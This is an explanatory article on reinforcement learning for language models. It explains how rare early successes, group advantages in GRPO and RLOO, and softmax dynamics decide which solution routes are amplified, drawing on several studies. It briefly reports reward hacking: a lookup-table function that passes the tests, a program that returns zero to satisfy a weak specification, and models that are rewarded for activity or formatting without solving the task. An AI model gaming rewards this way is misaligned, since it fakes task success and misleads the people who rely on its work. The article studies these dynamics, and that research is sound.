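# How rare early successes determine what reinforcement learning amplifies

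## How reinforcement learning learns from reward, and the claim about early successes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. For decades researchers applied RL mainly to games, robotics and other control problems. AI companies now also use it in one of the last stages of training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

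Trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that the system already produces now and then. If success is very rare, a few lucky attempts near the start of training supply nearly all of the signal. Training may also strengthen other features of those attempts, such as a style of reasoning, a choice of method or a shortcut. In 2026 Geodesic, a research group that studies what models carry into RL from their earlier training, described this as a rich-get-richer dynamic, in which a behaviour that a model happens to find early may become "locked in" over others that would have earned about as much reward. This idea combines several claims, some of which are much more certain than others.

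### Policy, rollout and reward

The policy is the model seen as a set of probabilities over what it does next, and training changes those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, illustrates this with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first the thermostat flips the switch at random, but over many trials it settles on heating the room when the room is cold.

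A language model differs from the thermostat in two ways that matter for early successes. First, its policy is far from random when RL begins, because the model has already learned from an enormous body of text (pretraining) and usually from examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model at this point is called the starting checkpoint, and its probabilities determine which attempts come first. Second, a language model usually gets one score for a whole response, rather than earning points all the time as the thermostat does. A complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is called a rollout.

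The score can come from a program that checks each response and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A short script extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, the check is often a set of tests. In another of his examples, a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number (each is the sum of the two before it) gets a reward of 1 if it returns the right values for n = 0, 1 and 10.

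Several different functions would pass those three tests. One calls itself repeatedly (recursion), another uses a loop, and a third looks up the three expected answers in a table, so it fails for any other n. Each is a route, a distinct way of obtaining the reward, whether or not the designers intended it. The lookup table is a small example of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require.

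A reward is sparse when nearly all attempts score zero. Sparseness depends on the policy as much as on the task, since a weak model can fail the same tests that a strong one passes easily. Researchers often describe sparseness with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is 1% for a single attempt and about 92% for 256. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@256 can already produce successful attempts, but only rarely.

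### From a score to a change in the model

The standard way to learn from such scores is the policy gradient. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, scores them, and gives each an advantage: how much better the rollout scored than the average it is compared with. Then it adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. A rollout with a positive advantage becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. As a formula, for a prompt x and a group of G rollouts y₁ to y_G:

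Δθ = α · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ is the set of parameters, α is the step size, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the policy gives that rollout. The gradient ∇ is the direction of parameter change that increases the expression after it fastest. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so every token in the rollout contributes a term to the update.

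Lambert derives the formula in full with a short piece of calculus. The goal is to maximise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y | x) · R(y) over all possible rollouts, where R(y) is the reward. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, so the gradient of that sum is the average of R(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over rollouts drawn from the policy. This average can be estimated by sampling. Subtracting a baseline from the reward turns R into an advantage, which reduces the noise without changing the average direction.

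The reward enters the derivation only as a multiplier, so the calculation needs no information about why an early success, or any other rollout, scored as it did. The average runs only over rollouts that the policy produces, so a solution that the policy never samples contributes nothing, however good it is.

Algorithms differ in how they compute the advantage. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) to language models. For each rollout, RLOO takes the reward and subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in its group. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the mean of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

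Take four rollouts, of which one succeeds, with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Under RLOO the other three rollouts average 0, so the success has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1. Each failure faces a group of others that average 1/3, and gets −1/3. Under GRPO the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each failure −0.58. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

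| Rewards in the group | RLOO, each success | RLOO, each failure | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | −0.33 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | −1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

Both algorithms reinforce a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group, and this effect grows with group size, much faster under GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Under GRPO, one success among 64 has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for a success in a group where half the rollouts succeed. Under RLOO, the figures are 1 and about 0.5. Lambert describes GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a bias toward prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. He adds that removing it has a drawback, because a hard problem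 with one correct answer may be the kind worth learning from.

Practical systems place some limits on the update. GRPO takes one from an older algorithm, PPO. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction within a batch, the algorithm stops pushing it up. With a limit of 20%, the setting in *Tulu 3*, the algorithm stops pushing up a token that started at a probability of 0.001 once it reaches about 0.0012. The limit has no effect when the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*. Systems can also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting checkpoint. *Tulu 3* does this, though Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.

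### Four claims about early successes

The thesis that rare early successes determine what RL amplifies breaks into four parts:

1. Gating: without a success there is nothing to reinforce.
2. Relative gain: a route that succeeds early gains on its rivals.
3. Indifference to route: the reward depends on the result and not on how the model reached it.
4. Lock-in: the early winner stays.

Gating follows almost directly from arithmetic. In the first row of the table, every advantage is zero, so the prompt has no effect on the model. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that finite groups of rollouts "can reinforce only the correct behavior they expose". According to Lambert, many developers plan around this by dropping problems that the starting checkpoint always or never solves and keeping those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This filter also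 removes problems the model solves only very rarely, so the thesis matters most for training that keeps the hardest tasks.

Several methods partly get around gating. A reward can give credit for each test passed, so that failed attempts differ in score before any attempt fully succeeds. *Tulu 3* deducts 10 points from responses that break off unfinished, which also gives wrong answers a signal, but that signal favours finishing a response over solving the problem. PPO compares each rollout with a learned prediction of its reward, so it can make failures less likely even when every attempt fails, but it still has no success to reinforce. Since all tasks share one set of parameters, practice on easy problems can make a first success on a hard one more likely.

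The claim about relative gain concerns the ratio between the probabilities of different routes. Probabilities add up to one, so when an update makes one rollout more likely, all the others together become less likely. The favoured route then appears more often in later groups and receives more updates. Its rivals need not become less likely, since two successful routes can both grow as failure becomes rarer, while one grows proportionally faster. The claim leaves open how long the lead lasts.

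If a recursion and a loop both pass the tests, they get the same reward and, within one group, the same advantage. Every token in a successful rollout also gets that advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step, a needless detour or a turn of phrase. So a trait, meaning any recognisable property of rollouts, can spread because it was present in rollouts that were rewarded. Geodesic extends the point to what it calls the model's cognition, because reward functions generally don't depend on a model's internal workings or its written reasoning, and a good result can therefore earn the same reward whichever motive or habit of thought produced it.

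RL does not require this indifference, which comes from the reward that designers choose. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, and a designer can subtract points for length or for a forbidden method, though plain RLVR does none of this.

Lock-in is the part of the claim that goes furthest beyond what the formula implies. A single update doesn't imply that a lead will last through thousands more, particularly if a better approach turns up later. Lock-in is also easy to confuse with two other things.

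### Prior dependence, path dependence and lock-in

An outcome shows prior dependence if it depends on the probabilities in the starting checkpoint. It shows path dependence if it depends on chance or the order of events during training, with the starting checkpoint, tasks and reward held fixed. Lock-in means that a route that dominates early stays dominant even though another route is as good or better.

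Suppose a starting checkpoint writes a correct recursive Fibonacci function once in a thousand attempts, a correct loop equally often, and otherwise fails. Two training runs start from this checkpoint and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines which rollouts are sampled. One run succeeds first with a recursion and later produces almost only recursions, while the other succeeds first with a loop and later produces almost only loops. This difference is an example of path dependence because it comes only from chance.

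Suppose one checkpoint is fine-tuned on textbooks full of recursion and another on textbooks full of loops. If runs from the first usually end in recursion and runs from the second usually end in loops, whatever the seed, that is prior dependence. Testing for it requires several seeds per checkpoint, because luck could produce the same contrast between single runs. The spread among runs from one checkpoint shows path dependence, and the gap between the two checkpoints' typical results shows prior dependence. In a mathematical model, Geodesic computes the exact average update instead of sampling rollouts. This removes chance, so any remaining difference between runs with the same reward and settings must come from their starting points.

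Social scientists have had the same trouble. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) says that writers confuse sensitivity to initial conditions with early path dependence. Sensitivity to initial conditions means that a deterministic process ends up somewhere different because it started somewhere different. Early path dependence means that early random events shape the odds of everything after them. Page reserves "path dependence" for cases in which the order of events can matter, while the looser sense usual in machine learning also includes cases in which only the number of each kind of event matters. In AI alignment, the term sometimes covers even more. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes maximum path dependence as a world where the mechanisms a network learns early strongly affect the outcome, vary from run to run and are never deleted. The last of these conditions is a form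 of lock-in, and the other two could hold without it.

Testing for lock-in requires further training in which an alternative earns more reward than the behavior that succeeded early. The simple recursive Fibonacci function recomputes the same values many times and becomes far too slow for large n, while the loop stays fast. Adding a test with a large n and a time limit therefore gives the loop a higher reward. If the recursion-writing run still writes recursions after long further training, the early behavior has locked in. Persistence is much weaker evidence when both solutions earn the same reward, because the reward then doesn't favor switching.

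The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, similarly distinguish three cases: an arbitrary winner that does no harm, a winner that proves inferior only in hindsight, and an inferior winner that persists even though a better option was known and attainable. They consider only the third a real market failure. An RL run that never samples the better route resembles the second case, because the policy had no evidence to act on, and gating alone explains the result. The strong form of lock-in occurs only if the policy samples the better route and receives more reward for it, but the old route still dominates.

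An early lead can also reinforce itself and still disappear. Page shows this with an urn of maroon and brown balls. Drawing either colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw, but a brown draw adds far more balls than a maroon one, so the urn ends up almost entirely brown however many maroon balls come out first. Similarly, loops could eventually take over in the run that began with recursion. Lock-in would then fail, but gating would still hold throughout, because recursion spread only after a recursive solution had passed the tests, and loops would spread only after the policy had sampled one that passed.

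## How the first success comes about

The number of training steps before the first success depends on the policy's success rate and how many rollouts the system samples at each step. If the policy solves a task once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. A batch of 1,024 rollouts (64 such groups) contains one 64% of the time, so the first success will probably come within a step or two. At a rate of one in a million, the same batch contains a success 0.1% of the time, and the average wait is nearly a thousand steps, longer than most of the training runs described below.

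The number of rollouts needed for the first success also varies between identical runs. At a success rate of 0.1%, one run in twenty succeeds within 51 rollouts, and one in twenty still has no success after almost 3,000.

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard, which is rarely true. Suppose instead that the policy solves one problem in a hundred 10% of the time and never solves the rest. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but a batch of 64 randomly chosen problems now contains a success only 41% of the time. When a solvable problem comes up, at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds 81% of the time. With a very low average, a few problems can therefore provide a steady signal while most provide none.

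If two routes can earn the reward, the chance that a given route comes first is its share of the total success rate. A checkpoint that writes a correct recursion nine times in 10,000 attempts and a correct loop once will succeed first with the recursion in 90% of runs. Most methods for getting a first success sooner also change these odds, because they raise the chances of some routes more than others.

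### Groups in which every attempt fails

When all the rollouts in a group score the same, the model learns nothing from them, and such groups can make up most of a run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. On about 70% of steps, the reward was zero and the model did not change. On the steps with mixed results, the average reward was 0.48. Isolated lucky successes would have given a much lower average, so the signal probably came from problems the model could already solve fairly often.

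DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, handles uninformative groups with dynamic sampling. As Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, it keeps only the groups whose rollouts differ in reward. This stops a batch from filling up with groups that contribute nothing, but it can require many rollouts. At a success rate of 0.1%, collecting 64 mixed groups of 16 rollouts would take about 4,000 groups, or 64,000 rollouts. Each success also counts for more if the update averages only over the kept rollouts. Dynamic sampling doesn't make a success more likely, though, and it would discard every group on a task with a success rate of zero.

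Sometimes the first success comes from fixing a simple fault in the setup. In Verma's first run on Countdown, a number puzzle, a length limit cut off every rollout before it finished, so every group failed. With a higher limit, some rollouts began to pass. Researchers should check for this kind of fault before concluding what a model can or can't do.

### Two runs that began near zero

Verma also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects on GitHub. The model issued commands in a sealed environment. At first it earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

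The first run collapsed within 30 steps. The policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma argues that the model settled on a short, safe output because it couldn't succeed. This is hard to reconcile with the update rule, since a group of identical failures doesn't push the policy in any direction. The collapse must have come from the rare mixed groups or from some other part of the set-up.

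Over five more runs, Verma adjusted the algorithm and added small rewards for actions such as running commands and changing the code. The last run was stable for 146 steps, but its average reward slipped from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181, and the model fixed essentially no more bugs than at the start. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The extra rewards had solved the problem of identical groups, but Verma writes that the gradient they created "pointed at activity rather than repair".

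The model produced few complete fixes but plenty of rewarded behaviour. Verma concludes that a model of this size solves too few such bugs for sparse rewards to work. That may be right, but the runs don't separate this explanation from the other causes Verma lists: the small number of tasks, the misdirected extra rewards and the lack of any check before the end of an episode.

Tan's experiment started almost as low but improved sharply. It used Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that proves whether a program meets a written specification. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 618 problems, with 16 problems per batch and eight attempts at each. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. The average reward on 265 held-out problems was 0.022 before training, 0.581 at its best (step 430) and 0.539 at the end.

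A starting reward of 0.022 could mean that about 2% of programs verified, or that none verified but 22% built and earned partial credit. In the first case, a batch of 128 rollouts would contain a verified program more than 90% of the time, so the first success would come very quickly. In the second, the model could learn from the partial credit. Neither case is comparable to a success rate of one in a million.

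The early successes were also easier than they looked. Tan inspected the outputs for five held-out problems at each checkpoint and found that some specifications were too weak. One problem called for a calculation about packing cowbells, but its specification required only a non-negative answer, so a program that always returned zero passed. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer.

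Tan then used a language model to filter out problems with weak or leaky specifications. On the remaining problems, the held-out reward began at 0.003, rose to 0.247 at step 120 and fell back to 0.097 by step 150. The loopholes had probably made first successes much easier to find. But the second run also drew on a wider range of problems and required a different output format, which could also help explain the gap.

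In a third run, a 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each problem and received the verifier's error messages between attempts. The share of held-out problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. At the start, about 70% of outputs failed because they were not in the required format. These format errors nearly disappeared first, then more programs built successfully, and the rate of verified programs rose more slowly.

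Tan designed this set-up to teach the model to repair its mistakes, but that mostly did not happen. In a sample of 256 successful training episodes, 242 succeeded on the first attempt and only 14 after a failure. Successful repairs were rare, so training had few of them to reinforce. The reward also fell by a quarter for each extra attempt, which favoured getting the program right first time.

### Which kinds of rarity slow learning

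Rewards can be sparse because few actions earn them or because they arrive only at the end of a long sequence. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, separate the two in a mathematical model. An agent chooses a series of movements and earns most of its reward only if it finishes close to a target. The average update is proportional to the probability of hitting the target, so an agent that starts far away hardly learns at all. When the starting distance is large, the learning time is roughly proportional to

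e^(E/2) / E

where E is the square of the starting distance, measured in units of the target's effective width. (The effective width includes the random variation in the agent's movements, since a more erratic agent hits the target from further away.) Moving the start from four widths to six makes learning nearly 9,000 times slower. Adding dimensions in which the agent has to be right also slows it exponentially.

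The number of movements has almost no effect. Because the reward depends mainly on the end point, the agent first learns to reach the target and then takes somewhat longer to find an efficient path. The exponential delay also disappears if the agent explores more widely when far from the target and less as it gets closer. Moving the start from four widths away to six then makes learning only a little over three times slower.

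The contrast is less clear for language models, because longer tasks can have rarer successes as well as later rewards. If a solution needs twenty steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, all twenty are right in only 0.08% of attempts. In Vastola and Rajan's model, longer tasks don't make success rarer in this way, because only the sum of the movements matters and one movement can make up for another. Their model also averages out the randomness of sampling, so it can show how starting far from success slows learning, but not how much depends on an early success by chance.

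### Finding a reward and learning to return to it

Long before RLVR, researchers tried to shorten the wait for a first success with exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for trying something new. One kind gives a larger reward for situations the agent has rarely visited. Another, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), rewards the agent when it predicts the result of its own action badly. A third rewards entropy, which keeps the agent's behaviour varied.

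*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) records when agents with these bonuses found a sparse reward for the first, second and third time. In DoorKey, one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. The figures below are averages over five runs, in thousands of frames (single steps of interaction).

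| Bonus | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,242 | 2,277 | 3,187 |
| Rarely visited situations | 496 | 558 | 783 |
| Entropy | 595 | 1,067 | 3,301 |
| ICM | 1,089 | 1,288 | 1,684 |

The agents with the entropy bonus found the reward well before those with ICM, but took almost twice as long to reach it a third time. Kayal and colleagues suggest that encouraging varied behaviour helps an agent stumble on a reward without helping it return. The evidence is thin, since there were only five runs and the standard deviation of the time the entropy agents took to reach the reward a third time was about 3.1 million frames, nearly as large as the average.

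The agents without a bonus waited about 1.2 million frames for their first reward, another million for the second and 0.9 million for the third, so one success barely shortened the wait for the next. A first success makes amplification possible, but a single update may not make a second success much more likely, because the update may be too small or may credit the wrong actions.

Each bonus also favours certain routes. A bonus for rarely visited situations leads the agent through unfamiliar places, and it works only if the agent can tell that they are unfamiliar. When Kayal and colleagues replaced the simple grid descriptions with images, the method that counts visits did poorly in most environments.

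Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019 for hard Atari games, keeps an archive of places the agent has reached, returns to promising ones and explores from there, so it favours routes that extend earlier progress. Hindsight experience replay, from 2017, relabels a failure as a success at a different goal. If a robot arm pushes an object to the wrong spot, the algorithm treats that spot as though it had been the target. This gives the agent successes from the first attempt, but they help only if skill at those other goals carries over to the intended one.

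### Routes that are rare but reliable

A language model often has a good method available from the start but rarely uses it. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) analyse this situation in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a task called parity. The model receives a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. This is easy if the model writes out the running product after each number, but learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard for a long list.

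In the training data, a fraction p of the answers show the full working, and the rest give only the result. A model that learns to predict this text will, with probability p, write out the working and get the right answer. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time.

Now suppose that each round of RL samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. All the worked answers survive but only half of the guesses do, so the share of worked answers rises from p to

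p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a worked answer in every round. Starting from 1%, the share passes one third after six rounds, and starting from 0.1% it takes nine. Above one third, a model that always picks its most likely next token will write out the working, because continuing after the first number is then more likely than stopping there.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple linear model and find the same pattern in small transformers. When the lists had 50 numbers and a quarter of the examples included full working, transformers trained only to predict text still did no better than chance after about ten million examples. RL then quickly raised their accuracy to 100%.

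This result complicates the idea that early successes decide what RL amplifies. If p is 1%, about 98% of the first rewarded answers are lucky guesses. RL still comes to favor worked answers over guesses, because they succeed twice as often per attempt. The number of early successes therefore matters less here than the success rate per attempt. The calculation assumes enough samples for worked answers to appear. If p is so small that none do, RL cannot amplify them.

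It also matters whether the model can carry out the route. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to RL too early, responses could grow longer without the model learning the task.

Supervised fine-tuning before RL, often called a warm start, can raise the probability of a route from almost zero to high enough for RL to find it. It favours the route shown in the examples, and developers may choose that route for safety as well as for skill.

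Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned it on examples, only 5% of which included the reasoning. RL then rapidly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with the reasoning in every example. At first it mostly gave short answers, and later it consistently wrote out reasoning like that in the examples. With further training, though, its responses became noticeably different from the examples, so the examples shaped the first successes but did not determine the final style.

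On-policy distillation does not need a first success. The weaker model makes its own attempts, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of a stronger model. Verma recommends this for tasks like SWE-bench, but the reported test was on grade-school mathematics. The score there rose from 89.5% to 90.5% on 200 problems, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Hints, partial credit and easier tasks

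Curricula, which lead up to a hard task through easier stages, have become a common response to sparse rewards in RLVR, according to *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026). An easier stage can be the same problem with part of the solution filled in, the same problem with a more generous reward, or a different problem.

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, used the first approach on 128 mathematics problems that a model had failed on every attempt. They gave the model partial solutions from a stronger model and gradually withdrew them until it could solve the problems alone. Across nine benchmarks, training on these 128 problems did at least as well on average as ordinary GRPO on a set of 2,000. Hints steer training toward the stronger model's route, since each success begins with text that the weaker model might never have written. Zhu and Han report that this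 kind of mismatch did harm, and that the harm was greatest when training used only the unsolvable problems.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead. Their task came from Manufactoria, a puzzle game about building factories that sort robots. They invented a programming language for the task so that a model could not have seen solutions. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems, with 128 attempts at each.

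A model that fails a problem 128 times in a row may still have a nonzero chance of solving it. If its success rate were 1%, it would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. If it fails 128 times on each of 100 test problems, however, those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate of no more than about 0.02%.

Sun and colleagues first trained the model with ordinary GRPO, rewarding it only when it passed every test, and it made no progress. They then rewarded it for the share of tests it passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. They continued training from that point with the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model fully solved fewer than 1% of problems, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

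The long flat period is consistent with waiting for a rare success. Each step in the standard set-up used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would give about one success every 13 steps. Partial credit got the model to the point where it could occasionally find a solution, but did not teach it the solution.

Partial credit reinforces whatever behaviour earns it most easily. In coding tasks, passing more tests is usually a step towards passing them all. A separate reward for formatting the answer correctly is riskier. Verma warns that a model can perfect the format while its accuracy stays at zero, and recommends giving no credit for format unless the answer is correct.

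Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried the third approach, easier problems, and compared it with changes to the algorithm. Their task was to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. At the start of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it.

Four RL methods stayed at a success rate of zero. One was a variant of GRPO, two tried to score individual reasoning steps, and one encouraged the model to get at least one of several attempts right. The step scores didn't help because they depended on whether solutions continued from each step succeeded, and none did.

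Prakash and Buvanesh then computed one method's scores from continuations by helper models that solved the task 65% or 85% of the time. This made at least half of the scores informative, but the model still failed, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. They suspect the helpers' behaviour differed too much from the model's own.

Mixing in an equal number of easier networks, with five branches of five points each, solved the problem without changing the algorithm. The model first succeeded on the small networks, and what it learned carried over to the large ones.

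Two other sets of easier networks did not work. When the easy networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer. When they had five branches of only two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. In both cases the reward levelled off at about 0.5, as it would if the model solved all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. Every attempt on the hard networks still failed, so they gave no gradient against the habits rewarded on the easy ones.

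## Why a route that succeeds first gains on its rivals

Once a policy begins to succeed, RL makes success more common, but several routes may share the gain. In the simplest mathematical model of a policy, if two routes earn the same reward, the one that starts with the higher probability pulls further and further ahead, and a few lucky successes can decide which route that is. This result depends on how the policy stores its probabilities, and some equally reasonable models keep the routes in their original proportions.

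### Probability times advantage

In the simplest model, the policy holds one adjustable number for each route, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of route i and πᵢ is its probability. Failure counts as one more option with its own logit. Raising a route's logit makes that route more likely and every other option less likely.

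If route i earns an average reward of rᵢ, the policy's average reward is R = Σᵢ πᵢ rᵢ. A small rise in zᵢ changes πᵢ at a rate of πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) and every other πⱼ at a rate of −πᵢπⱼ. Weighting these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives

∂R/∂zᵢ = πᵢ (rᵢ − R)

The term in brackets is the route's advantage, so training changes each route's logit at a rate equal to the route's probability times its advantage. The probability appears because the policy learns from a route only when it samples that route.

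Suppose routes A and B both earn 1 and failure earns 0, and the policy starts with A at 2%, B at 1% and failure at 97%. The average reward is 0.03, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.97. But A's logit rises at a speed of 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194 and B's at 0.0097. The ratio of their probabilities is e^(z_A − z_B), and its logarithm grows at

(π_A − π_B)(1 − R)

This is positive as long as A is more likely than B and some attempts still fail.

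*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of model by tracking e^(−z) instead of z. For route A, e^(−z) changes at a rate of −e^(−z_A) · π_A · (1 − R). Since π_A is e^(z_A)/Z, the exponentials cancel, leaving −(1 − R)/Z. Route B has the same rate, so the difference between e^(−z_A) and e^(−z_B) never changes.

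In the example, the logits can start at the logarithms of the probabilities. Then e^(−z) starts at 50 for A and 100 for B, and the gap stays at 50 throughout training. As A's value falls towards zero, B's can never drop below 50, and the ratio of A to B, which is 1 + 50/e^(−z_A), grows without limit. The three logits also keep the same total, because their speeds add up to zero. Together, these two facts fix the whole path:

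| Attempts that succeed | Route A | Route B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2 to 1 |
| 10% | 7.3% | 2.7% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 50% | 42.9% | 7.1% | 6 to 1 |
| 90% | 84.6% | 5.4% | 16 to 1 |
| 99% | 97.1% | 1.9% | 50 to 1 |

Route B's probability rises at first, peaks at about 7.4% when roughly 62% of attempts succeed, and then declines, even though every attempt that uses B still earns full reward. By then A's logit is rising so much faster than B's that A gains probability from B as well as from failure.

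The lead grows only because some attempts fail. If the policy used A two thirds of the time and B the other third, and never failed, both advantages would be zero and the ratio would stay at 2 to 1.

GRPO divides every advantage in a group by the same standard deviation. In large groups, this changes how quickly the policy moves along the path in the table, but not the path itself.

### From two routes to many

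Barzdukas and colleagues prove two general results about this model in Proposition 2.1. They assume that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps and that the rewards are not all equal.

- **Concentration:** the probability of every route that earns less than the highest reward goes to zero.
- **Amplification:** if two routes both earn the highest reward and one starts out more likely, the ratio between them keeps increasing.

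Concentration limits what an early lead can do, since an inferior route always loses in the end. Amplification applies only among the best routes.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the other best routes disappear or keep some share. In their model, the leader ends up with all the probability unless another route started exactly level with it. The logits have a constant total, and those of the inferior routes fall without limit, so the combined logits of the best routes must rise without limit. The gaps in e^(−z) between the best routes stay fixed, which puts a ceiling on every logit except the leader's, so only the leader's can keep rising.

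In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for GRPO. They treat the solutions to a problem as a small number of correct and incorrect types and average out the randomness of sampling. In this model, the correct type with the highest initial probability ends up with all the probability shared among the correct types.

In a follow-up, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, give a simple rule for which types gain. If yⱼ is a type's share of the correct solutions, its proportional growth rate has the same sign as

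yⱼ − Σₖ yₖ²

If three correct types have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the threshold for growth is the sum of their squared shares, or 34.5%. The third type shrinks from the start, while the second is just above the threshold and grows for a while. As the leader grows, the threshold rises above the second type's share, and the second type then shrinks too.

They also tested for this narrowing in language models, using GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter and a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with 16 attempts per problem. Software grouped similar solutions into clusters. The average number of correct clusters fell from 2.35 to 1.97 in the smaller model and from 3.36 to 1.45 in the larger one. Over the same training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 52% to 60% in the smaller model and from 14% to 46% in the larger one. A more accurate model produces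 more correct solutions to sort into clusters, so the fall in clusters understates the narrowing.

This supports the prediction of narrowing. It is weaker evidence that the initial favourite wins, because the averages don't show which cluster survived. The software also compares the text of solutions, and two solutions can look alike while using different methods.

However, this narrowing was not necessary for accuracy. When Rad and colleagues added a bonus for correct solutions from small clusters, the two models ended with 6.4 and 10.25 correct clusters and scored slightly higher on the AIME than they did with ordinary GRPO.

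An unreliable checker doesn't change which route wins in this model, as long as it rejects all correct routes equally often. Suppose a set of tests passes 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. A and B both earn 0.9 on average and failure earns 0.2, so the gap between success and failure shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Under the plain gradient, every logit follows the same path at 70% of its former speed. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues show that learning reverses only if the checker passes wrong answers more often than right ones. They confirmed the reversal by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. If the tests reject correct loops more often than correct recursions, though, the two routes no longer earn the same reward.

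### When one route earns more

A route with a head start can extend its lead for a while over a route that earns a higher reward. Early in training the average reward is close to zero, so a route's advantage is nearly equal to its reward, and its logit rises at a rate of roughly its probability times its reward. The logit of a route with probability 2% and reward 0.8 therefore rises at about 0.016, while the logit of a route with probability 1% and reward 1 rises at about 0.010.

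If failure again starts at 97%, the worse route goes from twice as likely as the better one to about 8.5 times as likely. At that point the worse route has 84% of the probability and the better one 10%. The average reward has risen to 0.77, so the worse route's advantage has shrunk to 0.03, while the better route's is 0.23. From then on the better route gains on the worse one, and the concentration result implies that it eventually takes over.

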